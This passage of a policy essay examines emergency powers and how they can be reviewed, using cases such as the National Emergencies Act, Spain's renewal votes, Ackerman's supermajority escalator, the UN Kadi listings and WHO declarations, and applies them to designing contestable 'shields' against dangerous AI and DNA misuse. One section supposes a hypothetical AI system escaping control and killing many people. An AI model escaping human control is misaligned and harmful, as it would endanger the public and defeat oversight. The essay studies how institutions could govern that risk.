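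The proportionality test compares total good with total harm, so it can also hide who suffers the harm. France's emergency measures after the Paris attacks of November 2015 fell most heavily on Muslims, most of whom had nothing to do with terrorism.

The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale thinks the criteria can also be too strict on people without power. Armed slave revolts in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had almost no chance of succeeding, yet many people now admire them. Floyd replies that she only requires a better chance of success than the alternatives offer, so a desperate revolt can qualify. Rebels who have no chance whatever they do would still fail this requirement, so for them Floyd turns to the philosopher Daniel Statman, who argues that hopeless resistance can still succeed in affirming the victims' honour. But if affirming honour counts as success, almost any act of defiance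 will meet the requirement.

### Emergency politics as a threat to democracy

Claudia Aradau (2004), in *Security and the democratic scene*, would reject the attempt to sort good emergencies from bad ones. She contrasts a democratic politics of universal norms and slow procedures with an exceptional politics of "speed and enemy exclusion", and argues that people must choose between them. Roe, in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, divides her argument into two charges, that securitization makes fast-track decisions normal and that it turns some people into enemies. Aradau's alternative is a form of emancipation in which excluded groups claim rights that others already have.

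Floyd can answer part of the first charge, because she does not equate an emergency with rule by decree. Legislatures often debate and pass emergency laws. The force of the second charge depends on the threat. Defending against an asteroid does not require hostility toward anyone, although frightened people do sometimes blame foreigners for an epidemic. Aradau's worry applies much more strongly to a defense against dangerous AI projects, which would designate particular people and companies as threats.

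Floyd could count damage to democracy among the harms in her proportionality test. A reader who sides with Aradau might object that a few officials would assess those harms in a hurry. That is a good reason to keep emergencies rare and open to challenge, but a less persuasive reason never to declare one, since slow procedures can also lead to deaths when a lethal disease is spreading.

### Four ways out of an emergency

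Floyd says when emergency treatment should end. Hansen describes what happens when it does, and distinguishes four forms of desecuritization.

*Change through stabilization* means that the parties stop treating an issue as a security matter while the underlying conflict remains. Détente is the original case. A later case may be the dispute over Hungarian minorities in neighbouring countries, which faded after the Cold War with encouragement from the European Union. The dispute resumed in early 2011, when Hungary granted citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians abroad and Slovakia saw this as nationalist meddling.

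In *replacement*, one threat leaves the security agenda as another joins it. Pinar Bilgin found this in Turkey after 1999, where some groups presented new issues as security problems and offered EU membership as the solution. Andreas Behnke, following Schmitt, believes that replacement always happens, because a political community needs an enemy.

*Rearticulation* resolves the danger itself, so the issue can return to ordinary debate. Hansen cites Kristian Åtland's work on Soviet and Russian policy from the late 1980s, in which issues moved from security to normal politics and no new threat took their place. This form is closest to what Floyd wants.

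*Silencing* removes an issue from public debate as well as from security. Megan MacKenzie describes how, after the civil war in Sierra Leone, women who had fought did not get the funding and attention that male ex-fighters received, even though the women's needs remained.

Hansen finds it sometimes acceptable to take an issue out of public debate. For example, if doctors found a cheap cure for HIV, officials might handle the disease as a technical matter for a while to avoid reviving panic. But suppressing debate can also lead to conflict later. Communist Yugoslavia suppressed discussion of the massacres that Serbian and Croatian forces had committed during the Second World War, and in the late 1980s politicians used those memories to rally people against their neighbours. This case supports Floyd's demand for restorative measures. Her preference for a public announcement is harder to follow,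 because the announcement would use the language of security.

Sometimes the people who raised an alarm want to soften it while the danger is still acute. *Strategic desecuritization under asymmetry* (He and Feng, 2026) explains this as an escape from a "security trap". A weak state that calls a problem a security threat gains attention and money, but it may also attract stronger states that pursue their own security interests and take control of the issue.

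He and Feng use climate diplomacy in the Pacific as their example. In the 2018 Boe Declaration, the region's leaders called climate change the greatest threat to their peoples' security and livelihoods. As competition between outside powers grew, the leaders kept the urgency but narrowed the security language. He and Feng trace this shift to the Blue Pacific Ocean of Peace Declaration of 2025 and the Pacific Resilience Facility, a regional fund that gives island governments more control over how they respond. This single case illustrates the theory but doesn't confirm it, since the islands' need for money might explain the fund just as well. Floyd's criteria allow leaders to pull back from security language in this way, because securitization is normally optional. The criteria would forbid it only if milder measures had already failed and the duty to secure had taken effect.

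### A probable but unproven threat

Suppose government inspectors believe a domestic company will finish training a dangerous AI system within two weeks. They put the chance that it escapes control at 60% and expect an escape to kill a million people. The company's engineers put the chance at 1%. Only an escape would prove the inspectors right. The government could seize the data centre now or ask a court for an inspection order, which would take two months.

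Several of Floyd's criteria are easy to apply here. A minister who mainly wants to help a competing company fails the test of intention. The government may stop this training run, but it may not detain the engineers arbitrarily or use the run as an excuse to close every AI laboratory. The court order would take too long, so the option of seeking one does not rule out a seizure. But if disconnecting the system from the internet during an inspection would work just as well, the seizure would fail the test of success.

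The proportionality test rules out surprisingly little. If a seizure would prevent 80% of the expected deaths, it would save 480,000 lives on the inspectors' estimate and 8,000 on the company's. Saving either number of lives probably outweighs the harm of closing one data centre for a few months. When the stakes are larger, the test barely restrains anyone, because even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths.

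The decision therefore depends on whether the threat has a "sufficiently high probability", but the criterion sets no figure. Most people would probably accept 60%. Many would reject 1%, although some would accept even that if a million lives were at stake. Floyd's criteria also do not specify whose estimate should prevail, and both the inspectors and the company have reasons to skew their estimates.

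The duty to secure is also uncertain here. If it begins only after milder measures have failed, a government with no time to try them would be allowed to seize the data centre but never required to. The duty would then be weakest when the danger is most urgent. Floyd could avoid this by treating an alternative as relevant only if it could work in time.

The end of the emergency would be harder to judge than the beginning. As with a pivotal act, nobody would learn whether the stopped project had been dangerous, so officials could keep saying that the danger remained. Under Floyd's timing criterion, officials should end the emergency once the threat is over, but the criterion doesn't give anyone else the power to decide that it is over.

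## Time limits and renewal votes

Lawmakers can write an end date into an emergency law, so that the emergency ends unless it is renewed and nobody has to prove that the danger has passed. A threat definition can expire in the same way, and an end date is the simplest way to keep the definition open to change. The 2001 authorization to fight al-Qaeda had no end date, so Congress never had to vote on whether it still made sense. US law does set an end date for national emergencies, but the date has achieved little because renewal is easy.

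### Fifty years of the National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying the effects of ending the only national emergency it knew to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". The committee found three more, including one over a postal strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). It also found about 470 provisions of law that gave the executive extra powers in an emergency.

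Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act, which President Ford signed in September 1976. It ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. A president must declare an emergency formally and name the laws he intends to use. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it. Every six months, each chamber of Congress is supposed to meet and consider a vote on ending the emergency. Originally, Congress could end it by a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature.

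The six-month reviews soon stopped. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered the emergency over Iran twice in 1980 and decided both times to leave it in place. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing an end to any emergency between then and 2005. Congress has come to treat the six-month vote as optional.

The Supreme Court removed the other check in 1983, in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*. The House of Representatives had overruled a decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country, and the Court held that Congress cannot change anyone's legal position by a vote that bypasses the president. Concurrent resolutions ending emergencies had the same defect, so in 1985 Congress replaced them with joint resolutions, which a president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who had helped write the Act, argued that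 this made little practical difference because a president and a Congress that disagreed would reach an impasse either way. But under the 1976 design, majorities in both chambers could have ended an emergency over the president's objection. Since 1985, a president has needed only a little over a third of the votes in one chamber to keep an emergency going.

| Emergency | Votes to end it | What happened next |
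|---|---|---|
| Southern border, early 2019 | House 245–182, Senate 59–41 | Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him |
| Southern border, September 2019 | Senate 54–41, House 236–174 | Trump vetoed it again, and the Senate fell seven votes short |
| COVID-19, March 2022 | Senate 48–47 | The House took no action |
| COVID-19, 2023 | Both chambers in favour | The resolution became law on 10 April |

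The last of these is the only resolution under the Act that had ended an emergency by February 2025, though members had introduced 16. A House majority can also switch off the Act's fast-track procedure. The House did so in June 2021 for a resolution by Representative Paul Gosar to end the COVID-19 emergency. Two days later Gosar introduced an identical resolution, and the House switched off the procedure for every resolution on that emergency.

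In February 2026, the House voted 219–211 to end the emergency that Trump had declared to impose tariffs on Canada, a result that the Associated Press (2026) called "largely symbolic". The Senate had passed a similar resolution 51–48 in April 2025. Both majorities were far below the two-thirds needed to override a veto, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2026) expected.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies that presidents had declared under the Act by late June 2026. By the dates in that list, at least 47 were still in force. The oldest was declared on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. On 3 November 2026, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended the emergency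 into its 48th year. The notice, just over a page long, says that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements.

An emergency can last for decades without being a mistake. Most of those in force support economic sanctions, and the law that presidents use for these sanctions requires a national emergency, so a president who wants to keep the sanctions has to keep the emergency. Many members of Congress who would never call Iran a sudden crisis still want sanctions on its government. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) describes an emergency as "sudden, unforeseen, and of unknown duration", and after 47 years only "of unknown duration" still fits Iran.

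### Spain's fortnightly votes

Under Spain's constitution, the government can declare a "state of alarm", the mildest of three kinds of emergency, for up to 15 days. To extend it, the government needs the consent of the Congress of Deputies, the lower house. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez declared a state of alarm on 14 March 2020 to confine people to their homes during the first wave of COVID-19, and then had to ask the Congress for an extension every two weeks.

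| Date of vote in 2020 | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 321 | 0 | 28 |
| 9 April | 270 | 54 | 25 |
| 22 April | 269 | 60 | 16 |
| 6 May | 178 | 75 | 97 |
| 20 May | 177 | 162 | 11 |
| 3 June | 177 | 155 | 18 |

Sánchez never lost a vote, but he had to bargain for the later ones. In May he wanted an extension of about a month and settled for 15 days to win the support of a small centrist party. The emergency ended on 21 June. Infections had fallen steeply by then, so it might have ended around then anyway. The clearest effect of the votes was to make the government defend the lockdown in public every fortnight to people who could end it.

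The same constitution worked less well a few months later, because a legislature that can choose the time between votes can give up most of its control in the first one. Sánchez declared a new state of alarm in October, and on 29 October the deputies extended it for six months in a single vote, by 194 to 53 with 99 abstentions. Spain's Constitutional Court later ruled that such a long extension was unlawful, but the emergency was already over.

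### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed a system for the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when a government may detain many people without the evidence that courts normally require. Its main feature, which he called the "supermajoritarian escalator", would make the emergency powers harder to renew each time.

| Period | Share of the legislature that must agree | Votes needed in a chamber of 350 |
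|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None | None |
| Next two or three months | A majority | 176 |
| Next two months | 60% | 210 |
| Next two months | 70% | 245 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 280 |

Under this rule, with a first period of two months, Sánchez would have needed 210 votes in late May. If the Spanish deputies had still voted as they did, he would have been 33 short.

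Ackerman expects the later thresholds to influence the government from the start. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it at first, when a bare majority would pass it without them, and later oppose it without looking soft on terrorism. The escalator also limits how far a government can escape a high threshold by letting an emergency lapse and declaring it again. If renewal already required 80%, a new declaration would at first require 80% too, and the threshold would then fall in steps every two months.

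A government that needs its opponents' votes will be tempted to hide its mistakes from them. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees immediate access to all documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing majority would choose the one it found least objectionable.

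Ackerman justifies emergency powers as a way to reassure a frightened public and prevent a second attack, whereas the Copenhagen School ties them to survival. He argues that attacks like those of September 11 do not threaten the existence of an established Western democracy. The need for reassurance and prevention fades within months, so a short time limit is easier to defend than it would be for a danger that might last for decades.

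### Two objections

Some critics object that a well-designed emergency procedure makes emergency rule respectable. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, begin by criticizing "talk of leaving the Constitution behind" in times of peril. On this view, a government with the votes of 51% of the legislature could lock up thousands of innocent people and correctly say that it had followed the rules.

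Ackerman replies that the alternatives are worse. Judges tend to give way during a panic, as the US Supreme Court did in 1944 when it upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes, and later governments can then rely on those rulings. The legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet had suggested that officials instead break the law openly and then ask the public to forgive them. Ackerman fears that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue will keep doing it.

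The American record gives each side some support. Before 1976, emergencies lasted for decades with no review procedure, so the lack of one did not keep them rare. The National Emergencies Act then gave presidents an orderly way to declare emergencies, and they have used it 91 times. A procedure seems most likely to legitimize emergencies without limiting them when the same person can declare and renew them.

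The other objection is that when parties vote as blocs, a dominant party can meet the rising majority requirements alone. South Africa's 1996 constitution contains what Ackerman calls the first such escalator, which requires 60% of the National Assembly for each extension after roughly the first four months. The African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any opposition votes. Ackerman's answer is to keep raising the threshold.

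In an evenly divided legislature, a high threshold gives the opposition a veto. Such a threshold would have ended Trump's border emergency quickly, since only 41 senators voted to keep it. But it would also have required 80% support for the COVID-19 emergency by the autumn of 2020, before any vaccine was available. The opposition could then have ended the emergency to embarrass the president, or demanded something unrelated in return for its votes. Ackerman designed the system for occasional attacks and admits that it would not survive a long campaign of them.

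Strict limits can also lead governments to use other laws. During the pandemic, South Africa's government avoided the 60% rule by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it a month at a time. It lasted two years. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of up to 90 days and one extension of up to 60. In 2021, the Polish government used its one extension to keep journalists and aid workers away from the border with Belarus. When the extension ran out, parliament passed an ordinary law that let the interior minister keep the area closed. Ackerman had warned that Poland's absolute limit would tempt officials to act illegally. They changed the law instead, which left fewer checks on the closure than the emergency had.

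### How many mistakes survive

An expiry date can make a mistaken threat definition less likely to last. Suppose reviewers examine such a definition once a year and have a 0.2 chance of removing it each time. Its chance of surviving five reviews is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the definition instead lapses every year unless a legislature renews it, and legislators renew it with probability 0.6, its chance of surviving five votes is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

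The improvement comes from the lower chance that a mistaken definition survives each round. An expiry date lowers that chance because delay, indifference and disagreement can now end a definition that they would otherwise have kept in place. It does little if renewal is almost automatic. If a president can renew by publishing a short notice and does so 95% of the time, about 77% of mistaken definitions will last five years, more than twice as many as under the weak reviews.

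Reformers in the United States therefore want Congress to decide whether emergency powers are renewed. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes a reform in which these powers expire automatically unless Congress votes, through a fast procedure, to extend them. If Congress did not approve an emergency, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also bar the president from using those powers for it during the rest of that president's term.

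The calculation assumes that legislators consider the question afresh each time, but renewal may become a habit. If the chance of renewing a mistaken definition rises from 0.6 in the first year to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and then 0.95, about 29% of mistaken definitions survive all five votes, and the expiry date achieves little more than the weak reviews would have. Ackerman's rising thresholds counteract this by making each renewal harder as legislators get used to it.

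Sound definitions can lapse too. Suppose a review wrongly removes a sound definition 2% of the time, and a legislature fails to renew one 5% of the time, through deadlock or inattention.

| Out of 100 of each kind, number left after five rounds | Stays unless reviewers remove it | Lapses unless legislators renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken definitions | 33 | 8 |
| Sound definitions | 90 | 77 |

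The expiry rule removes 25 more mistaken definitions and loses 13 more sound ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the rule is worth having only if losing a sound definition does less than about twice the harm of keeping a mistaken one. That may well be true of a power to detain suspects, but it is less likely to be true of defenses against engineered viruses, where one gap could kill millions of people.

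Such gaps do happen by accident. The Brennan Center notes that a second emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because one renewal came unusually early and the next came too late. A shield's founders could reduce this danger by letting different powers expire at different times. The authority to destroy a laboratory's equipment might lapse after a few months without a vote, while the authority to screen orders for dangerous DNA might last several years. If legislators missed the earlier deadline, the shield would lose its power to use force but could still detect threats and warn people.

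## Outside review and designs for contestable shields

A vote on renewing a threat definition does little for someone whom officials have wrongly designated under it. Legislators vote on the rule, often months later, but that person needs someone to re-examine a single decision. The United Nations list of people linked to Al-Qaida is a well-documented test of such review, because the list began without any and the UN added some under pressure.

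### A list without hearings

In October 1999 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1267, ordering sanctions against the Taliban for sheltering Osama bin Laden. It extended them to bin Laden and his associates in December 2000. A committee of all fifteen Council members kept the list of those under sanctions. Any government could propose a name, which was added if no committee member objected by a deadline that was at first as short as 48 hours. Every UN member state then had to freeze the person's money and, from 2002, refuse them entry. The committee held no hearing and showed the person no evidence.

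An asset freeze needs some surprise, since a person who is warned can move the money. But the committee offered no hearing afterwards either. Until 2006, a listed person had to persuade a government, usually their own, to request their removal from the list. Any committee member, including the one that had proposed the name, could then block the request.

### Kadi in the European courts

The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list on 17 October 2001. The European Union added him to its own list, and he sued. In 2005 a lower EU court held that judges generally could not review EU measures that carried out Security Council orders.

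The EU's highest court disagreed in September 2008. It held that EU courts must review every EU act, whatever its origin, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court’s ‘Kadi II’ judgment* (2013), which recounts the case. Nobody had told Kadi even the reasons for his listing, and the judges found that his rights of defence "were patently not respected" (quoted in Statewatch, 2012). They gave the EU three months to give its reasons before the annulment took effect, as Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008) reported.

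The European Commission, the EU's executive, obtained the UN committee's summary of reasons, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and kept him on the list. In July 2013 the court annulled that decision too. It ruled that the authority must prove its reasons if they are challenged, and that the listed person does not have to disprove them. One detailed and substantiated reason is enough to support a listing. Most of the reasons against Kadi were detailed enough for him to answer, but nobody had produced evidence for any of them. European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) adds that the Commission had no evidence to produce because it had only the UN's summary.

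The court found that the EU had frozen Kadi's money for more than a decade on allegations the EU could not support, though the court did not find him innocent. The ruling made little difference to him, since the UN had already lifted its own sanctions in 2012.

After the case, other governments faced the possibility that courts would undo compulsory Security Council sanctions. *European Commission Et Al. V. Kadi (E.C.J.)* (2017) argues that the case "opened a major gap" in the sanctions system and may have contributed substantially to the system's decline. An asset freeze works poorly if money can move freely through one large economy. But the UN committee could have narrowed that gap by giving governments evidence that would stand up in court, or by reviewing its own listings.

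### The Ombudsperson

In December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment, the Security Council introduced a form of review by creating an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only advise, and a single committee member could still keep a name on the list.

In June 2011 the Security Council reversed the default. If the Ombudsperson now recommends removal, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it, or a member refers the case to the Council and the Council decides to keep it. One member who accepts the recommendation can therefore stop the committee from overruling it. In the office's first decade, the committee never overruled a recommendation to remove a name.

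In a review, the Ombudsperson spends four to six months collecting information from governments, then questions the petitioner, usually in person, and writes a report for the committee. The test is whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. The process took about 14 months in two recent cases that ended in removal, those of Yassine Chekkouri and Lionel Dumont.

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The committee had decided 105 of them through the full procedure, granting 72 and denying 33. As a result, 67 people and 28 organizations had left the list.

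Those figures do not mean that 69% of the list was wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to petition, and the Ombudsperson considers only whether a listing is justified today. Someone who left Al-Qaida ten years ago can be removed from the list even if the original listing was justified. For the same reason, someone the committee listed by mistake never receives a finding that the listing was a mistake.

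In the *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who became UN Ombudsperson in 2022, described other weaknesses. People still cannot defend themselves before they are listed. In the two cases that ended in the six months before the report, seven governments did not answer his requests for information. Petitioners now receive a redacted copy of his findings, but the public does not, so outsiders cannot check his reasoning. Many listed people also seem not to know that they can petition.

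The office also lacks full independence from the UN administration that houses it. In one case Malanjum had to cancel an interview with a petitioner because the UN had no money for the trip, and the committee allowed two extra months. His consultancy contract depended on budget approval. He announced his resignation in March 2025, to take effect that October. A government that dislikes a reviewer's decisions may be able to weaken the review by underfunding it, without overruling any decision.

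Political change can also take a group off the list. The committee removed Al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian group, on 27 February 2026 (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2026). By then the group's founder, Ahmed al-Sharaa, was president of Syria. Governments that wanted to deal with him had a reason to revisit the listing, which they would not have had with an ordinary petitioner.

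### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The UN list targets people and binds governments, whereas the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declares emergencies about diseases and can only make recommendations to governments. The WHO's procedure is more open, and it shows how a body can act before the evidence is complete.

The International Health Regulations, a treaty revised in 2005, define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. A government that finds an unusual outbreak answers four published questions: Is its impact serious? Is it unexpected? Could it spread abroad? Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.

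WHO's director-general convenes a committee of outside experts but makes the final decision on whether to declare an emergency. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox although the committee's members opposed it nine to six. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. An affected country can present its views to the committee and propose ending the emergency, which gives it the kind of standing that Kadi lacked in 2001.

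The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether the COVID-19 outbreak qualified as an emergency. It met again on 30 January, and Tedros declared one that day. An independent panel, led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared it at the first meeting. The panel also called February 2020 a "lost month", because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. An earlier declaration might have saved a week, but governments lost more time than that by not responding sooner.

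WHO has also faced the opposite complaint, that it exaggerated a threat. After the 2009 influenza pandemic proved milder than many had feared, critics made this accusation and pointed out that some of WHO's advisers had ties to drug companies. WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret to protect them from pressure, and published them only in August 2010. The secrecy made a charge of bias hard to refute. WHO has named the members of later committees.

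Amended rules took effect on 19 September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States. They create a higher level of alert, a "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or likely to, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Negotiators dropped a proposal for a lower level, which would have let WHO raise an early alarm without declaring a full emergency. A committee that is unsure, as the COVID-19 committee was, therefore still has to choose between a full emergency and none.

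Other governments' reactions can also harm a country that gives a warning. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted flights from southern Africa against WHO's advice. The International Health Regulations require governments to explain such measures, but WHO cannot force governments to lift them. A shield that depends on people reporting dangers would have the same problem if those people faced sanctions for their reports.

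### Review in the DNA screening network

These cases suggest five choices for a shield's designers. They could separate the people who define threats from those who operate the shield, publish criteria and evidence, let targets and affected outsiders bring challenges, take provisional action before a slower confirmation, and make software definitions reversible. The DNA screening network, whose wider definition delayed about 50,000 harmless orders a year, can illustrate what each would involve.

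An expert body would write the definition, the companies that make DNA would apply it, and a separate panel would hear challenges. Neither the experts nor the companies should judge these challenges, because the experts risk blame when the definition is narrow and the companies lose sales when it is wide. The panel would also need several years of funding set aside, to avoid Malanjum's difficulties.

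The network could publish the categories of DNA it looks for, the reasons for each, and its yearly error figures. It would share the most sensitive technical details only with approved researchers. Biologists have begun to do something similar. When a Microsoft-led team published its study of redesigned toxins in 2025, it gave the most sensitive data to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which decides who may see it. If the network held a customer's order, the customer would at least learn which category the order had matched and could explain what the DNA was for.

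Customers should also be able to challenge the definition itself. UN petitioners can argue that they do not belong on the list, but not that "associated with" Al-Qaida is too broad a test. If customers contested one in 50 flagged orders and each challenge took five hours, the panel would need about 5,000 hours a year, as many as all the network's reviews take under the narrow definition. If vaccine researchers could instead show that one rule was causing most of their delays, a single hearing might settle hundreds of cases.

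People who think the definition is too narrow, such as those who live near a laboratory and fear an accident, should also have the right to challenge it. Some of them could not safely complain in their own names, so an organization could bring a challenge on their behalf.

When researchers discover a new way to make a toxin, a duty officer could add it to the definition immediately, but the addition would lapse after 90 days unless the expert body heard objections and confirmed it. Individual orders need a different rule. Releasing every order that reviewers failed to examine in time might send out a dangerous virus, while holding them all would let the network delay customers indefinitely at no cost to itself. The network could instead release most orders at the deadline, keep holding those that closely match the worst pathogens, and compensate harmless customers for the delay.

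Every version of the software would have a number, and the network would record which version flagged each order. Before switching to a new version, engineers could run it on the previous year's orders without holding any of them. In the earlier example, they would have seen the 40,000 extra false alarms in advance. If the expert body later withdrew a rule, the network could find every customer flagged under that rule and correct their records.

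Restoring the earlier version of a program does not always undo the damage from a bad update. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to the rules its software uses to detect attacks. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which needed repair by hand. A network that gave new rules to a few companies first would limit the harm from a similar mistake.

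The precedents for these choices vary in strength.

| Design choice | What institutions have tested | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate defining from operating | The UN Ombudsperson is outside the committee that lists people, but that committee both applies the definition and decides on removals | Three separate bodies with secure funding |
| Publish criteria and evidence | WHO publishes its criteria and its committee's advice; EU judges require reasons and evidence for a listing | Regular publication of a shield's error rates |
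| Let targets and outsiders challenge | Listed people can petition the UN, and affected countries can address WHO's committee | Challenges to the definition itself, including by people who find it too narrow |
| Act fast, confirm slowly | WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months | Automatic expiry of a shield's emergency rules, with different defaults for the most dangerous items |
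| Make software definitions reversible | Software companies routinely number, test and withdraw updates | A duty to trace and clear everyone whom a withdrawn rule affected |

Even the tested choices come from institutions that had days or months to act. Nobody has tried all five together or used them to control an automated system that can apply force.

### Time, secrecy and bad faith

Review may come too late to help. Kadi spent almost 11 years on the UN list, and a petition still takes more than a year. A shield against dangerous AI might have only minutes to act, too few for a panel to examine the case first. Its designers could limit the software to reversible steps, such as cutting a data centre's network connection, and require human confirmation before anyone destroyed equipment. Even a brief disconnection could harm a hospital that relied on the centre. If a threat ever did require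 destruction within minutes, reviewers could only test the rule on simulated cases beforehand and compensate innocent owners afterwards.

Openness can help attackers. If a screening network published exactly how closely an order must match a known toxin to be flagged, someone could alter a sequence until it fell just below the limit. EU judges can partly address this problem by examining secret evidence themselves and deciding whether the secrecy is justified. If it is, the listed person may receive only a summary, and the judges consider whether the person's inability to reply makes the evidence less reliable. If it is not and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judges decide the case without it. The Ombudsperson also has 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information. These methods protect sources, but they leave some mistakes uncorrected.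 If an informant confuses a man with his cousin, the man may be the only person who could spot the error, but he may never see the informant's statement.

Challenges can also serve people who profit from denying a danger. Tobacco companies spent decades paying to spread doubt about the harm from smoking, and a large AI company could contest every designation to gain time for its project. The UN procedure guards against this tactic by keeping a listing in force while the Ombudsperson considers a petition and by requiring new information from anyone who petitions again. Malanjum sent back one repeat petition in the six months to March 2025 because it contained nothing new. A shield's review panel could also require challengers to reveal who is paying them.

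Keeping a measure in force during a challenge protects the public from delaying tactics, but a slow review then prolongs the harm to an innocent person. Access to a lawyer also matters. Of the 112 petitions that the Ombudsperson had accepted by March 2025, 64 came from people or organizations with a lawyer. Malanjum did not hold petitioners to strict formal rules, but he found that a lawyer helped them state their reasons clearly and consistently. In 2024 his office was preparing an online workshop for lawyers willing to represent petitioners for free.
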